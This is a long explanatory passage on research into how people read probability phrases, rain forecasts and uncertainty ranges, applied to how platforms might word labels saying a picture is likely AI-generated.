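AI checkers still use "confidence" in both senses. The detector panel in LeeYouk and Karahalios's mock feed gave a confidence percentage for whether AI was involved, while Microsoft's grades describe how well a tool can reconstruct a file's history. Someone who reads "AI-generated, low confidence" can't tell whether AI probably didn't make the picture or the tool had little evidence.

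### A key that few people consult

Budescu and colleagues recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. Each read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and gave the probability they thought its authors intended, along with the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group of 65 saw only the words. Another 67 also saw the panel's key and could reopen it at any time. The remaining 91 saw a range printed beside each phrase.

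The key helped slightly. On average, 13% of the ranges given by people without it fell wholly inside the official ranges, compared with 19% of those given by people who had it. For "very likely", the shares were 3% without the key and 6% with it.

The same team repeated the test in 2012 on a nationally representative sample of Americans, and in 2014 on almost 11,000 people in 24 countries. The table shows how often readers' best estimates fell inside the panel's range. The figures for the two later studies come from Wintle and colleagues' summary. The 2009 paper pools the two groups that saw no printed numbers.

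| Study | Words alone | Key available | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, university community | 47% (pooled) | 47% (pooled) | 59% |
| 2012, American public | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| 2014, 24 countries | Not tested | 27% | 40% |

The American public did no better with the key than without it. In the 2014 study, people could open the key through a link, and did so for about one sentence in eight. Printing the range helped in every study, but most of the public still gave estimates outside it.

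People's failure to check the key explains only part of this. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment with intelligence reports, people who opened the key gave ranges that overlapped the official ones by 44% on average, and people who used the pop-up gave ranges that overlapped by 49%. The average was 66% when the sentence itself included the range.

*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports the test of NATO's phrases described earlier, in which people who saw numbers did much better than people who saw only words. All of these readers had seen NATO's key minutes before and could check it again before answering, which about 55% did. In the words-only group, those who checked it again came closer to NATO's meaning, but not as close as people who saw the numbers.

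Mandel and Irwin also gave some readers a key that listed the phrases in order without numbers. These readers' best estimates were about as accurate as those of readers who got the full key. A definition on a help page would therefore probably do little to help users interpret "Likely AI-generated", even the few who read it.

### The pull toward the middle

When readers misjudge the panel's phrases, they mostly err toward 50%. The table shows the median answers from the 2009 experiment.

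| Phrase | Official range | Median without printed numbers | Median with printed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70% in a sentence about whether recent decades were warmer than any other half-century in 500 years. Budescu and colleagues doubted that the panel's authors meant a figure that low. The wider public's readings were even closer to the middle of the scale. In the 2012 study, the average reading was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", only ten points apart, though the two terms were meant to lie on opposite sides of the scale. In the 2014 study, most people read "very likely" as about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

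A scale of AI labels would work worst at its ends. Suppose a platform labels a witness's phone video "Very unlikely to be AI-generated", meaning a chance below 10%. If viewers read the phrase as the volunteers did, the typical viewer would think the video had a one in three chance of being fake. At the other end, the driver in the flood example should ignore a picture if the chance that it is fake is above 80%. A driver who took "very likely" to mean less than 70% would make a needless detour because of a picture that was almost certainly fake.

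The test sentences may explain some of the pull at the low end. Budescu and colleagues had swapped "unlikely" or "very unlikely" into four of the panel's sentences so that each phrase appeared equally often. Three of the six low-probability sentences were double negatives, such as the statement that it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who lost track of the negatives would give a high number instead of a low one.

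More recent British readers did much better. The supplement to *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 93% of the people who interpreted "unlikely" put it inside the panel's range, at an average of 19%. But that range covers a third of the scale, so it is easy to hit, and these readers were paid online participants, about two-thirds of whom had degrees.

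Neither objection explains why readers also took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended, since the phrase appeared in plain sentences and has a narrow range. People answering 50% to mean "don't know" also doesn't fully explain why estimates shifted toward the middle. When Mandel and Irwin left those answers out, the average estimate was about 12 points from the middle among people who saw only words and 17 points among people who saw only numbers.

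These experiments asked people what probability the panel's authors intended, not whether they believed the authors. They therefore support a weaker claim than the one Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) drew from them, that the panel's language sows doubt among the public. Someone can think a platform means that a picture is 70% likely to be fake and still be sure that it is fake.

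Readers' interpretations had no consistent link with their attitudes to the environment in the 2009 experiment, but in the 2012 sample they varied with political ideology and beliefs about climate change. The benefit of printing numbers was the same whatever people's views. Supporters and opponents of a politician might likewise interpret the label "Likely AI-generated" differently on an embarrassing picture of the politician.

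### What a number beside the word adds

The word-and-number format, such as "likely (66–100%)", makes readers' interpretations more precise as well as more accurate. In the 2009 experiment, the gap between the lowest and highest probability that a typical reader would accept for "very likely" fell from 26 points to 16 when the sentence included the range. For "likely" it fell from 30 to 23. The share of readers who gave at least one weaker phrase a higher probability than a stronger one also fell, from 64% without numbers to 50% with them.

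The width of the printed range also affects how readers interpret the wording. Some volunteers saw the panel's own wide ranges, while others saw narrower ranges within them, ten points wide for "likely" and five for "very likely". Readers of the narrow ranges accepted a span of 19 points for "likely", compared with 32 for readers of the wide ones. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggested letting authors narrow the range when the evidence allows it. For example, a report could call one finding "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)".

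A platform could also give different probability ranges to pictures that have the same label but different evidence. But Budescu and colleagues hold that a message should be as precise as the evidence behind it. A narrow range on a weak detector's result would make readers more certain but no more accurate.

The format of the range also affects how people read it. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and others in which people gave answers farther from the middle of the scale when the range had both ends written out ("66–100%") than when it had only one ("> 66%"). The medians from 2009 fit this finding. Readers who saw "very likely (greater than 90%)" typically answered 90%, the only number shown, although the phrase covers everything above it. Many probably copied the figure. That may be enough for a label, since a viewer can compare the copied figure with the risk they are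 willing to take, but it doesn't show that they understand a probability of 90%.

Critics of the combined format question the need for the word. Mandel and Irwin found that readers did no better with the word than without it. They also cite a study of cancer treatment in which some people read that a side effect was "common" and affected up to 1 in 10 patients, while others read only the number. Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who saw the word overestimated it by much more.

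A word can also change which outcome people imagine. Psychologists have shown people a chart of possible results, such as different amounts of sea-level rise, and asked them to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise by ...". Many choose an amount higher than any on the chart, which would have no chance of happening. Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested whether adding a figure prevents this, using both "unlikely (20% likelihood)" and "20% likelihood (unlikely)". People still chose these extreme values when the figure followed the word. In a label, a number in brackets after the word may not undo what the word suggests.

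The reasons for keeping the word alongside the number are mostly practical. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a paper for a meeting of the panel, Budescu (2016) argues that the combination suits both readers who like words and readers who like numbers. Senders can also get used to it. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that printed figures such as "very unlikely (1/10)" in its reports from 2004 to 2011. Its analysts resisted at first because they feared the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their estimates.

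### Fitting the key to the readers

An organisation can also change its definitions to match what people already take the words to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues developed a way to do this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017). In the American part of the 2014 study, people had said what the four phrases meant to them in daily life. The researchers used these answers to place the boundaries between phrases where they would produce the most agreement. They found that the panel's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much too narrow and too close to the ends of the scale.

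They then tested the new boundaries on British and Australian readers. About 40% of their interpretations of the panel's sentences fell inside the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Printing the numbers produced roughly the same gain in the 2014 study, but changing the boundaries takes up no space on the label. Budescu recommended that the panel adopt such ranges, remove the overlaps and always print the numbers.

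A platform could survey its users before deciding which scores to call "likely". But most readings still fell outside the new ranges, because readers disagree and no boundary can suit them all. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, conclude from this and similar work that organisations can't effectively assign fixed meanings to probability phrases. They recommend that senders give precise numbers instead.

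### Phrases in translation

Global platforms show their labels in dozens of languages. The panel publishes in six, and *Lost in Translation?*, a study of British and Chinese readers, notes that translation adds another source of variation, since a translated phrase has to convey the same probability to people with a different language and culture.

The 2014 study, which used 17 languages, found in all 25 of its samples that readers took the panel's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Printing the numerical range with the phrase improved understanding in every sample and made interpretations more similar across languages. Dhami and Mandel report that non-native speakers distinguish less sharply between phrases for high and low probabilities, so they may need the numbers most.

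These findings are relevant to China's labels, which use two hedges, 可能 and 疑似, that have no agreed English equivalents. Numerical probabilities would translate exactly, but the Chinese rules define the hedges by type of evidence and give no probabilities for platforms to print.

### What "unlikely" suggests about the evidence

Readers may also judge the quality of the evidence by the choice of phrase. Juanchich and colleagues tested this in eight experiments with 4,150 people in Britain, comparing "unlikely" with positive phrases such as "a small probability". In one experiment, 481 people put both "unlikely" and "a small possibility" at about 20%. But 48% thought that a climate scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

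In another experiment, 802 people each read one version of a panel forecast about 3°C of global warming and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

| Wording of the forecast | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |
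| It is likely that it will not | 40 |

People use "unlikely" in conversation to contradict someone who seems too sure, which may be why it sounded like dissent. The numerical range worked like the positive phrase. The effect of wording was smaller, and sometimes absent, when the forecast exceeded what people already expected. In this experiment, the wording also didn't change how concerned people were, so a change in perceived agreement doesn't necessarily change feelings or behaviour.

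A viewer might similarly take "Unlikely to be AI-generated" to mean that somebody had claimed the picture was fake, or that checks had given conflicting results. "Small chance that AI made this" would avoid the hint of a dispute, but it would draw attention to the possibility of AI. These experiments didn't test labels on pictures, so both effects are guesses.

### From climate reports to AI labels

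The readers in these studies had better conditions for careful reading than people scrolling through a feed. The Illinois volunteers received $10, most took up to 45 minutes, and they were told to think about what each phrase meant. Viewers on a social platform might not notice a range printed in small type, so printed numbers could help less on a label than they did in the experiments. The subject also differs, because people have opinions about the climate before they read a forecast but may know nothing about a particular picture beyond what they can see.

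The 2009 paper points out that people can disagree about a sentence because they read "likely" differently or because they have different ideas of the event. The volunteers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level, perhaps because the first event is vaguer. "AI-generated" is vague in the same way, since it could describe a whole picture or the removal of two vehicles from a photograph. Budescu and colleagues advise defining the event first. For an AI label, that could mean writing "70% chance that AI changed part of this picture".

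The greatest difference is that when the panel prints "likely", a group of experts has weighed the evidence and judged the probability to be above 66%, whereas a detector only produces a score, which the platform has to turn into a probability without knowing the base rate. If the platform in the earlier base-rate example knows only that between 1% and 10% of its posts are machine-made, the chance that a flag is right is somewhere between 16% and 68%, which runs from "unlikely" to "likely" on the panel's scale.

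The platform could print "16–68%", and some viewers could use it. The editor would still hold the flood picture back, and the driver would still believe it, because even 68% is below the driver's threshold of 80%. The label wouldn't help somebody whose threshold was 50%, because the range includes 50%. When the panel's authors can't support a probability, they can report their confidence and describe the evidence. A platform in the same position could print "Detection software flagged this picture" and leave out both the word and the number.

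## What weather forecasts show about giving the public numbers

Weather services have given the public numerical probabilities for decades. The US National Weather Service has included the chance of rain in its public forecasts since 1965. Researchers have tested whether people understand these percentages, whether the percentages improve their decisions, and whether people still trust them after a forecast has been wrong.

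### What "30% chance of rain" means

The Weather Service defines the percentage in a rain forecast as the chance that a measurable amount of rain or snow, about a hundredth of an inch, will fall at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. If the forecasts are calibrated, your street gets measurable rain on about 30 of every 100 days with a 30% forecast. The percentage does not measure how long or how heavily it will rain.

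The phrase "at any given point" matters because rain may fall on only part of the area. If there is a 60% chance that showers will form, and any showers will wet half of the area, the chance of rain somewhere in the area is 60%, but the chance at a randomly chosen spot is 30%.

By the late 1970s some meteorologists wanted to drop the percentages from rain forecasts because surveys suggested that the public misunderstood them. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, pointed out that people could misunderstand either the number or the event it describes. They surveyed 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students. On two questions about the number, 65% and 90% answered correctly. The most common mistake on the harder question was to expect rain on "exactly" two out of ten such occasions.

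People had much more trouble understanding which event the forecast described. Only 39% knew that it meant rain at a particular point, while 56% thought it meant rain somewhere in the area. Removing the number didn't help, as 28% identified the event correctly when the forecast was "precipitation is likely today". A platform that replaces "70% AI" with "Likely AI-generated" to avoid confusing people could run into the same problem, since neither label explains what AI is supposed to have done.

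Experts can also misinterpret rain probabilities. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), a research review for the US weather agency, gives the accepted meaning as rain "somewhere in the forecast area", the answer that Murphy and colleagues had marked as wrong.

### What the percentage refers to

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of 750 people in public places in five cities. They were asked whether the forecast in the title means rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time tomorrow or in 30% of the region. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose days, which is closest to what meteorologists mean. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, only a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was time. People in those four cities also most often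 picked days as the least sensible of the three.

Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that forecasts cause this confusion by leaving out the reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to. Readers then supply their own. In open-ended answers, several people thought three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought 30 out of 100 clouds would be black.

How many people misread a chance of rain depends heavily on the answers a survey offers. Only 3% of the Oregon group chose time and 3% chose area, perhaps because the other two options were longer and more carefully worded. Ripberger and colleagues describe a later study by Juanchich and Sirota that offered a simpler correct answer, that a given percentage of computer simulations predict rain. The vast majority of people chose it. The surveys are good evidence that readers interpret the same figure differently,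 but weaker evidence about how many readers are confused.

Long exposure to percentages doesn't reliably fix this. Dutch forecasts had included them since 1975, but people in Amsterdam did no better than people in cities with much less exposure. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose days, but the correlation was only 0.2. Some official explanations made matters worse. The Dutch weather institute's website described the percentage as the forecasters' certainty, then gave a key in which 10–30% meant rain "almost nowhere" and 70–90% meant rain in almost all regions.

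An AI label with a percentage invites the same misreadings:

| Reading of "30% chance of rain" | Matching reading of "70% AI" | What the reader takes as settled |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on 30 of 100 days like tomorrow | AI made 70 of 100 pictures like this one | Nothing about this picture |
| Rain for 30% of the day or in 30% of the region | AI made 70% of this picture | AI was involved |
| Three in ten forecasters expect rain | Seven in ten checks flagged this picture | The checks disagreed |

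Only the first reading gives viewers a probability they can compare with their own threshold. Even then, they need to know which pictures count as "like this one", because the chance that a picture with a given score is machine-made depends on the base rate in that group.

Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the reference class and ruling out common misreadings. A platform could follow this advice by writing, "Of 100 pictures here with this result, about 70 are AI-made. This is not the share of the picture that AI changed." That is long for a label, but the first sentence alone would remove most of the ambiguity.

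### When a chance becomes a certainty

The time and region readings also remove the uncertainty, because someone who thinks it will rain for 30% of the day is sure that it will rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters, so they felt certain of a side effect that most or many of them would never have. Patients seemed less anxious when the psychiatrist began saying that three to five out of every ten patients had such problems.

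Misunderstanding a chance of rain barely changes what people do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among those who thought the percentage in a forecast referred to days, 54% among those who thought it referred to time, and 51% among those who thought it referred to region.

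The stakes are higher with the picture of the flooded street. The driver would dismiss it only if the chance that AI made it were at least 80%, so a driver who reads "70% AI" as a chance should heed the picture. A driver who reads it as the share of the picture that AI made will conclude that AI certainly made most of it, ignore it and drive into the flood.

Intermediaries can also report a probability as a certainty. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that when forecasters supplied percentages, journalists converted them into "it will rain or it will not rain". A news site could do the same with a label saying that a picture may be AI-generated, by reporting that the platform had "identified" the picture as fake.

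People also do the opposite and add doubt to a forecast that contains none. Ripberger and colleagues cite several studies in which overwhelming majorities did so. If viewers treat AI labels the same way, a firm "Made with AI" won't make them completely certain either, and each will have to guess how much doubt to add.

### Decisions with and without a probability

Knowing the definition matters less if people can use the number anyway. Joslyn and LeClerc tested whether they can in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), using a computer game about salting icy roads. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiments in detail.

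In the first, 304 psychology students each managed a road company through 120 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 of game money on salt, or spend nothing and pay a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. They then saw the actual temperature. The best players earned a few real dollars. Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. This is the same kind of threshold as the editor's 5% and the driver's 80%.

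Everyone saw a forecast of the night's low temperature. One group saw only that, and a second also got advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% threshold. A third saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a fourth saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The probabilities were calibrated. The temperature forecasts were off by about 3°F on average on half of the nights and by about 6.5°F on the other half.

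The table covers the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The avoidable cost is how much worse a group's choices were than the best possible ones, based on the probabilities and ignoring luck.

| Shown with the temperature | Avoidable cost per night, smaller errors | Avoidable cost per night, larger errors | Trust in the forecasts, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
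| Advice to salt or not | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Both groups that saw a probability made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than the group that saw only a temperature. They salted less often when it wasn't worthwhile (16% of nights, compared with 26% for the groups without a probability) and more often when it was (77% compared with 70%). Their decisions also worsened less when the forecast errors doubled. Whether the probability was given as a percentage or a frequency made no reliable difference.

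Few of the students who saw a probability had worked out the best strategy, and only two of the 155 reported weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Those in the percentage group who named a cut-off put it at about 31% on average, almost twice the correct figure. They still did better than students who had to guess the risk from the temperature.

Three of the results are less encouraging for a platform. First, when the chance of freezing was 17–23%, the students who could see the probability salted less often than the others, even though salting was worthwhile. A one-in-five chance evidently seemed too small to spend money on. The news editor has a similar problem, because a label of "10% chance of AI" should be enough to hold a picture back but looks reassuring.

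The second is that giving people a probability didn't reduce the loss of trust after larger errors. The groups given a probability trusted the forecasts more throughout, but when the errors doubled, their trust fell by about as much as the other groups' did.

The third concerns first impressions. The other 134 students saw the less accurate forecasts first, and showing them a probability had no reliable benefit for their decisions or trust, even after the forecasts improved. All the students who started with the worse forecasts rated the better ones 2.36 for trust, compared with 2.86 among those who started with the better ones. A platform that introduces percentages while its detector is still weak might therefore get little benefit from them later.

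The advice did surprisingly little, although it was based on the correct threshold. In a follow-up experiment with 169 students, LeClerc explained the mathematics behind the advice to some and its long-run benefit to others, but neither explanation improved decisions or trust. LeClerc suspects that people resist advice based on somebody else's tolerance for risk. A platform that labels everything above its own cut-off also chooses a risk tolerance for its users, though a label about origin is less direct than an instruction.

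Combining advice with a probability worked better. Among 178 students in a third experiment, the expected cost per night was $1,121 with only a temperature, $1,034 with advice and a percentage, and $1,054 with advice and a frequency. LeClerc concludes that advice also helps people act on low probabilities, but the data give little support for that. On nights with a 17–23% chance of freezing, students failed to salt the roads 60% of the time with advice and a percentage, 51% with advice and a frequency, and 55% with only the temperature.

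### False alarms

A warning based on a low threshold will usually prove unnecessary. In the first experiment, with the more accurate forecasts, it froze on only 17 of the 42 nights when students were advised to salt. On average, students took the advice for three nights before they first ignored it. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether false alarms were why students ignored the advice.

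In this version of the game, 388 students played 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. The penalty was $5,000, so salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached 20%. The researchers varied the probability at which the decision aid recommended salt. Some students saw only the recommendation and the temperature, while others also saw the chance of freezing. The table shows expected costs per night, the lowest possible being $920.

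| Aid advised salt from | Needless warnings | Freezing nights missed | Cost, advice only | Cost, advice and percentage | Trust out of 6, advice only | Trust out of 6, advice and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

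Students followed the advice less closely and made worse decisions when the aid issued warnings at probabilities of 10% or higher, with 68% of warnings wrong, than when it issued them at 20% or higher, with 64% wrong. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the researchers considered this the first controlled evidence of a cry wolf effect in weather decisions, although the effect was moderate.

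Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% to issue fewer warnings, a proposed remedy for false alarms, did not reliably improve decisions, trust or compliance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the percentage cut the avoidable cost from about $130 a night to $71 and made students more likely to follow the advice. Trust at that threshold rose from 2.42 to 2.83, which could have been chance, but across all four thresholds the groups with a percentage trusted the forecasts more.

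Trust was a poor guide to how useful the warnings were. On average, it was highest when the aid warned only if the chance of freezing was at least 40%, although the aid then missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. A platform that chose its cut-off by asking users how much they trusted its labels could end up labelling very little and missing many fakes.

At the best threshold in this game, warnings were wrong almost two-thirds of the time. When missing an event does much more harm than a false alarm, a good warning system has to give false alarms often, and printing the probability lets people know to expect them. The editor, whose threshold is 5%, should want warnings about many pictures that turn out to be genuine.

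Some detectors are even weaker. If one picture in ten were machine-made, the specialised detector that did worst on pictures from X would be wrong more often than the warnings in any version of the game. A false flag also harms the photographer, whereas needless salting only wastes the company's money.

### Named risk levels

Weather services also use ordered categories, which are the closest thing in forecasting to graded AI labels. The US Storm Prediction Center rates the risk of severe thunderstorms on a scale that rises from marginal through slight, enhanced and moderate to high. From everyday English, readers have little reason to rank "moderate" above "enhanced", so someone who sees one word without the full scale could easily misjudge the risk. China's labels have the same weakness, because a viewer who sees only "suspected" can't tell that the rules rank it below "may be".

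People may also judge a category by the one that came before it. Ripberger and colleagues report a "trend effect", in which a "moderate" risk worries people more after an upgrade from "low" than after a downgrade from "high". A platform that rechecks a picture with a better detector might change its label from "Likely AI-generated" to "Possibly AI-generated". Viewers who had seen the first label could take the second as nearly clearing the picture, while new viewers would see a warning. A percentage might not prevent this, but it would show how much the estimate had changed.

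### What the wider research shows

Ripberger and colleagues began their review with 327 studies from weather, health and other fields. They found that simple probabilistic forecasts led to better decisions, more trust or better understanding than single-value forecasts in nearly all the studies that compared them. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), concludes that average people can use well-presented probabilities, and that these generally improve their decisions.

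The 15 papers that Ripberger and colleagues cite for the advantage of probabilistic forecasts are not fully independent evidence, because Joslyn is an author of at least eight of them. The road-salting experiments measured university students' decisions in a game, where they had few distractions and the forecast was the main thing on the screen. Ripberger and colleagues also note that experiments on numerical formats rarely use representative samples of the US population.

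According to the review, giving a specific probability tends to help, but a general reminder that forecasts are only estimates can undermine trust. "Detection tools can make mistakes" is the AI equivalent of that reminder. It applies equally to every picture, so it doesn't help a viewer judge any one of them.

Forecasters increasingly rely on this research. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, has since reviewed 25 years of work on probabilistic forecasting. The Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* (2026) rejects the old assumption that people can't understand probabilities in forecasts. One of its ideas for showing a 30% chance of rain is a row of ten weather symbols, three of which show rain. A platform could likewise show a 70% chance that a picture is AI-made as ten small pictures with seven marked as AI-made, which would make it harder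 to misread the 70% as the share of the picture that AI made.

### Where the comparison with AI labels fails

Forecasters can check their probabilities every day. Suppose they give a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 50 of them. If the true chance had been 70%, the number of wet days would have varied around 70 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6. Fifty is more than four standard deviations below that, so the forecasters would know their figure was wrong and could correct it.

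People who see AI labels seldom find out whether a label was right. Someone who learned the truth about one labelled picture a month would need more than eight years to collect 100 cases. A platform could collect them faster, but fact-checkers mostly investigate pictures that have spread widely or caused a dispute, so the cases they check are a poor sample of the feed.

The students in the salting game had the same advantages as weather forecasters. Their probabilities were calibrated by design, and they saw the outcome after every decision. The experiments therefore show that people can use good probabilities when they get immediate feedback, but not that people would benefit from seeing a detector's percentage when its error rate is unknown.

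Forecasters also have long weather records, which give them the base rate of rain for a place and season. *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984) notes that efforts to quantify forecast uncertainty began more than 75 years earlier. A platform has no comparable record of machine-made content, and the base rate can change within months when a new image generator becomes popular.

The weather also doesn't react to the forecast, but someone who wants a fake picture to pass as real can keep altering it until a detector gives it a low score. If a platform printed "10% chance of AI" on every picture with a low score, the label would appear on ordinary photographs and on these altered fakes. Even if the figure were right on average, it would be much too low for pictures from people trying to deceive, and viewers couldn't tell which pictures those were.

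## Does admitting doubt cost trust?

A platform that labels a picture "Possibly AI-generated" admits that it doesn't know, and it may fear that users will think less of it. Scientists, doctors and journalists have long had the same fear about admitting uncertainty to the public. Whether the fear is justified depends on what people stop trusting. Viewers may doubt that AI made the picture, doubt the platform, or become more suspicious of online information in general. Doubting that AI made the picture is a sensible response to a hedged label, and the label has failed if it doesn't produce that doubt. Losing trust in the platform, or in online information as a whole, would be a real harm.

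### A range against a bare warning

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of whether admitting doubt costs trust. It reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, India's tigers or the rise in global temperature. Everyone saw a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only the figure, another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third also read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale.

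| Shown with the figure | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| A range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| "Some uncertainty" | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the figure as less certain, but it didn't reliably reduce their trust in the figure or the writers. The bare warning reduced trust in the figure by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point.

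The warning also lowered trust in the figure in the later experiments, but there was no reliable loss of trust in the source in any of them. Across all four experiments, the bare warning lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. The range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 and trust in the source by a negligible 0.03.

Another experiment compared seven ways of expressing doubt about a fall in unemployment. Calling the figure "estimated" didn't lower trust, but it didn't make readers see the figure as less certain either. Writing "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" also didn't lower trust, while "116,000 (±99,000)", which gives the same interval, lowered trust in the figure by about half a point. That difference may be partly chance, because neither format reliably lowered trust in a repeat of the experiment that used migration figures.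 Migration is a divisive subject in Britain, and people with negative views of it trusted the figures and the civil servants less, but they reacted to the admission of uncertainty as everyone else did.

When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people rated the figure as about equally uncertain. They suspect that readers had no way to tell whether a range was wide or narrow. If a platform labelled one picture "60–80%" and another "40–100%", viewers might likewise treat the two labels much alike.

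In the BBC test, the site randomly showed readers of a live article in October 2019 one of three versions of the UK unemployment rate: "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Of these readers, 1,531 answered a short survey. The range made the rate seem slightly less certain but had no reliable effect on trust in the rate, the statisticians or the journalist. This is good evidence that a news outlet can print a narrow range without losing trust. The test did not include a bare warning, the format that lowered trust in the other experiments. The readers who chose to answer also rated the statisticians' trustworthiness highly, at 5.28 out of seven.

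### Other countries and other subjects

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding "(range between 10% and 34%)" lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the bare warning lowered it by 0.26. The warning also lowered trust in the people who produced the figure by 0.12, while the range had no reliable effect. These losses are much smaller than those in the 2020 experiment. The effects on trust in the figure varied little between countries, with the clearest exception in South Korea, where the range lowered trust more than elsewhere.

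In a second study, 2,309 people in Britain saw either the current number of COVID deaths per day or a forecast for the following week. They considered the forecast more uncertain but trusted it no less, and the bare warning lowered trust in both figures. Neither format changed trust in the source. This matters for AI labels because a label describes a picture that already exists, while the research on rain and climate forecasts concerns future events. On this evidence, people tolerate doubt about the present about as well as doubt about the future.

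Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in the figure or its source in either study. But average trust can stay the same when some people gain trust and others lose it. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research on ranges for environmental health risks, in which between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

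### Why a number and a vague warning act differently

People generally prefer a known risk to an unknown one, a tendency psychologists call ambiguity aversion. A range shows readers how far off the figure could be, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves them to guess. In the unemployment example, the range was about 5% either side of the figure, but a reader who saw only the verbal warning could easily have imagined much more. Van der Bles and colleagues also suggest that precision makes an admission of doubt look less like incompetence. A stated range implies that someone has measured the uncertainty.

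Words still reduced trust more than numbers did when the researchers softened the warning to "slightly higher or lower", so the size of the possible error can't fully explain the difference. Saying that a figure is uncertain seems to draw more attention to the doubt than a range in brackets does.

"Detection tools can make mistakes" is a bare warning that uncertainty exists, while "70% chance that AI made this" is closer to a numerical range. "Possibly AI-generated" is harder to place, because Kerr and colleagues distinguish the statements they tested, which say that uncertainty exists, from probability words such as "likely". *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reviews the evidence on single hedging words. Several studies found that "might" and "could" had no effect on trust in the source. But people sometimes judge advisers more harshly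 for saying "probably", and one study found that "sort of" made a worse impression on people with weaker scientific reasoning.

A small hedge may therefore reduce trust in a platform only slightly. But that might be because readers overlook it, as they did with "estimated". A viewer who reads "Possibly AI-generated" as "AI-generated" won't trust the platform less for being unsure, but won't give the photographer the benefit of the doubt either.

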